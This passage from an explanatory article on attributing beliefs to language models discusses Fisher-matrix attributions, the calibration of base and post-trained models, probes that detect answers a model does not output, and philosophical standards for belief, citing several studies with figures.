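∇ log P(k) = Σ_{z means k} (p(z)/P(k)) ∇ log p(z)

This averages the scores over the wordings, which gives the first weight a Fisher value of zero and leaves the second at 0.21.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are calibrated about claims, meaning that their confidence is close to their accuracy. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Their tests covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and dataset. Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

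Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that training on cross-entropy produces this calibration as a side effect, because a simple adjustment to a miscalibrated model would lower its loss. The model can learn that adjustment only if it can predict from the question what its answer will mean, which it often can't do when it reasons in writing first. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a slight majority of their answers, or less than half. The same model can therefore assign different confidence to the same claim, depending on the form of the answer.

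### Prompts, roles and post-training

The most probable output may not be something the model treats as true. Given the words "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a well-informed model should give "Sydney" a high probability because it has learned that the capital is Canberra. An attribution for "Sydney" would then explain how the model describes a common mistake.

Role-play creates a similar problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes scenes in which a character can't hear, understand, see or read something. Models often wrote the character's replies as if the character had that information. Net use of the hidden information averaged 60.7 percentage points across the four kinds of scene, and the figure was the same for replies where the model had correctly answered a check question about the scene. The replies a model writes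 for a character can therefore conflict with its answers to direct questions.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also changes the output probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both measures are in per cent, and the post-trained models used their usual chat format:

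| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points, and the chat format accounted for only 2.7 of those points. The post-trained models were also more confident in the same claim when the prompt presented it as their own answer than when it came from a user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure of confidence.

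The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between answers was not. The first two were trained with cross-entropy, which penalises miscalibration, while preference training uses a different objective.

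Post-training appears to change a model's knowledge less than its outputs. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the true statement into the model's run on the false one, and recorded where this pushed its verdict towards "TRUE". For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these locations before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. This shows that the model keeps its facts in the same places, but not that every fact survived. States copied from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to shift the verdict, which suggests that post-training also added new representations.

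*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions extracted from base models' hidden states could also raise or lower the confidence that post-trained versions expressed. The post-trained models may therefore still have an internal confidence signal, and their overconfidence might come from a failure to read it out.

Changes in output probabilities affect attributions even if the model's knowledge stays the same. If post-training raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.7 to 0.95, the Fisher value of its logit would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05.

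### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A model can also encode a right answer while giving a wrong one a higher probability. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher.

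The external scores used only token probabilities, either for the answer or for "True" when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was right. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. In all three models, the probe found more knowledge than any external score did. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

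One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Target outputs sampled from Gemma would almost never include the correct answer, which would also have almost no weight in the exact Fisher matrix.

Part of such a gap may come from how researchers read the outputs, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the external scores didn't. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model always answered "YES". They measured how often a valid conclusion scored above an invalid one, with 0.5 meaning chance. A probe reached 0.964, but the difference between the model's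 own "YES" and "NO" logits reached 0.887 without any training.

Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but a strong bias towards "YES" stopped it from changing the answer. Correcting that bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the logits was less than 0.01. An attribution that starts from the top answer would miss this information, because the top answer was always the same. The contrast between the two logits preserves it, but the Fisher value shrinks if the bias makes the model nearly certain.

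Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improve error detection when a classifier already uses the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. On the same scale, the gain for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.004 on open-ended cybersecurity questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on the world as well as the output, so a model need not represent it.

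These results show that an accurate probe is weak evidence of hidden knowledge until one has compared it with all the information in the outputs. They don't refute Gekhman and colleagues, who ranked competing answers to the same question instead of detecting errors across questions.

### Structure that leaves no trace in the outputs

The Fisher matrix doesn't capture structure that has no effect on the outputs for the inputs studied. Weights that store the capital of Kazakhstan may have a Fisher value of zero on the Australia prompt, even though they affect the answer to a question about Kazakhstan. Braun and colleagues' decomposition method relies on this kind of difference between inputs.

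Adding inputs would reveal the Kazakhstan weights, but it might not reveal redundant mechanisms. Suppose two mechanisms each add 1 to a signal that supports Canberra, and a later layer caps the total at 1. A small change to either mechanism has no effect, so both have a Fisher value of zero, but removing both would eliminate the signal. Using real labels wouldn't help, because the gradients would still be zero.

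Removing whole mechanisms can expose this redundancy, but the resulting KL divergence measures only how far the predictions moved, not how much internal structure the removal destroyed. Equal divergences in two models therefore don't imply equal damage. If we removed 95 per cent of the mechanisms in a small language model, its predictions might change a great deal. In a much more capable model, the remaining 5 per cent might still be enough to predict most common tokens, so the divergence could be small even though the model had lost most of its knowledge of rare subjects.

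### Conditions for calling something a belief

Whether a language model has beliefs depends partly on what we require of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, all of which are matters of degree. The last column of the table applies them to output probabilities:

| Condition | What it requires | Can output probabilities meet it? |
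|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer | Yes |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims | Partly, but nothing guarantees it |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Partly, since the link between tokens and claims depends on the prompt |
| Use | The model uses it as a belief to determine its output | No, because they are the output |

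Token probabilities always add up to one, but this makes them coherent only over strings of text, not over the claims the text expresses. When Villuri and colleagues negated their question, which reversed all the right answers, the small model still mostly answered "YES" and its accuracy fell to 38 per cent.

Internal representations can fail these conditions too. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on simple facts but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate once the data included negated sentences. To test whether a model uses its representation of a claim, they suggest changing that representation from true to false and checking whether the model performs worse.

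Gradients could provide a first check on whether the model uses what a probe finds. If v is the direction the probe reads in the hidden state, and F is the Fisher matrix for that state, then vᵀFv estimates how strongly a small change along v affects the predictions. A value near zero suggests that the model isn't using what the probe found, unless another mechanism compensates. A large value shows that the direction affects the output, but the direction could have that effect without playing the role of a belief.

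Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as a rational holder of those beliefs, whether or not it represents them internally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case they inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

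For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Outputs can therefore justify attributing beliefs to a model, but on this account a belief is a pattern across many prompts, and any one answer is a noisy measurement of it. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs changed as a model reasoned, so a belief may belong to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

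In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have them, current methods may not measure them correctly.

### Labels as evidence about learning

A label gradient shows how training on an example would change the model, but it doesn't measure belief either. If we treat the three logits as the weights, a training step of size 0.1 on the capital-city sentence changes them by (−0.07, 0.08, −0.01). Canberra's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.22, and Sydney's falls from 0.7 to about 0.67. The gradient correctly describes the effect of training even when the text is wrong. If the sentence ended with "Sydney", the gradient would show how training reinforces the mistake.

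Labels are therefore suited to studying learning and error, including finding mislabelled examples. But a label gradient can be large even when the text matches what the model believes. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and "It's Canberra" 0.01, a text with the second wording produces a loss of 4.6 and a large gradient, although both wordings name the same capital.
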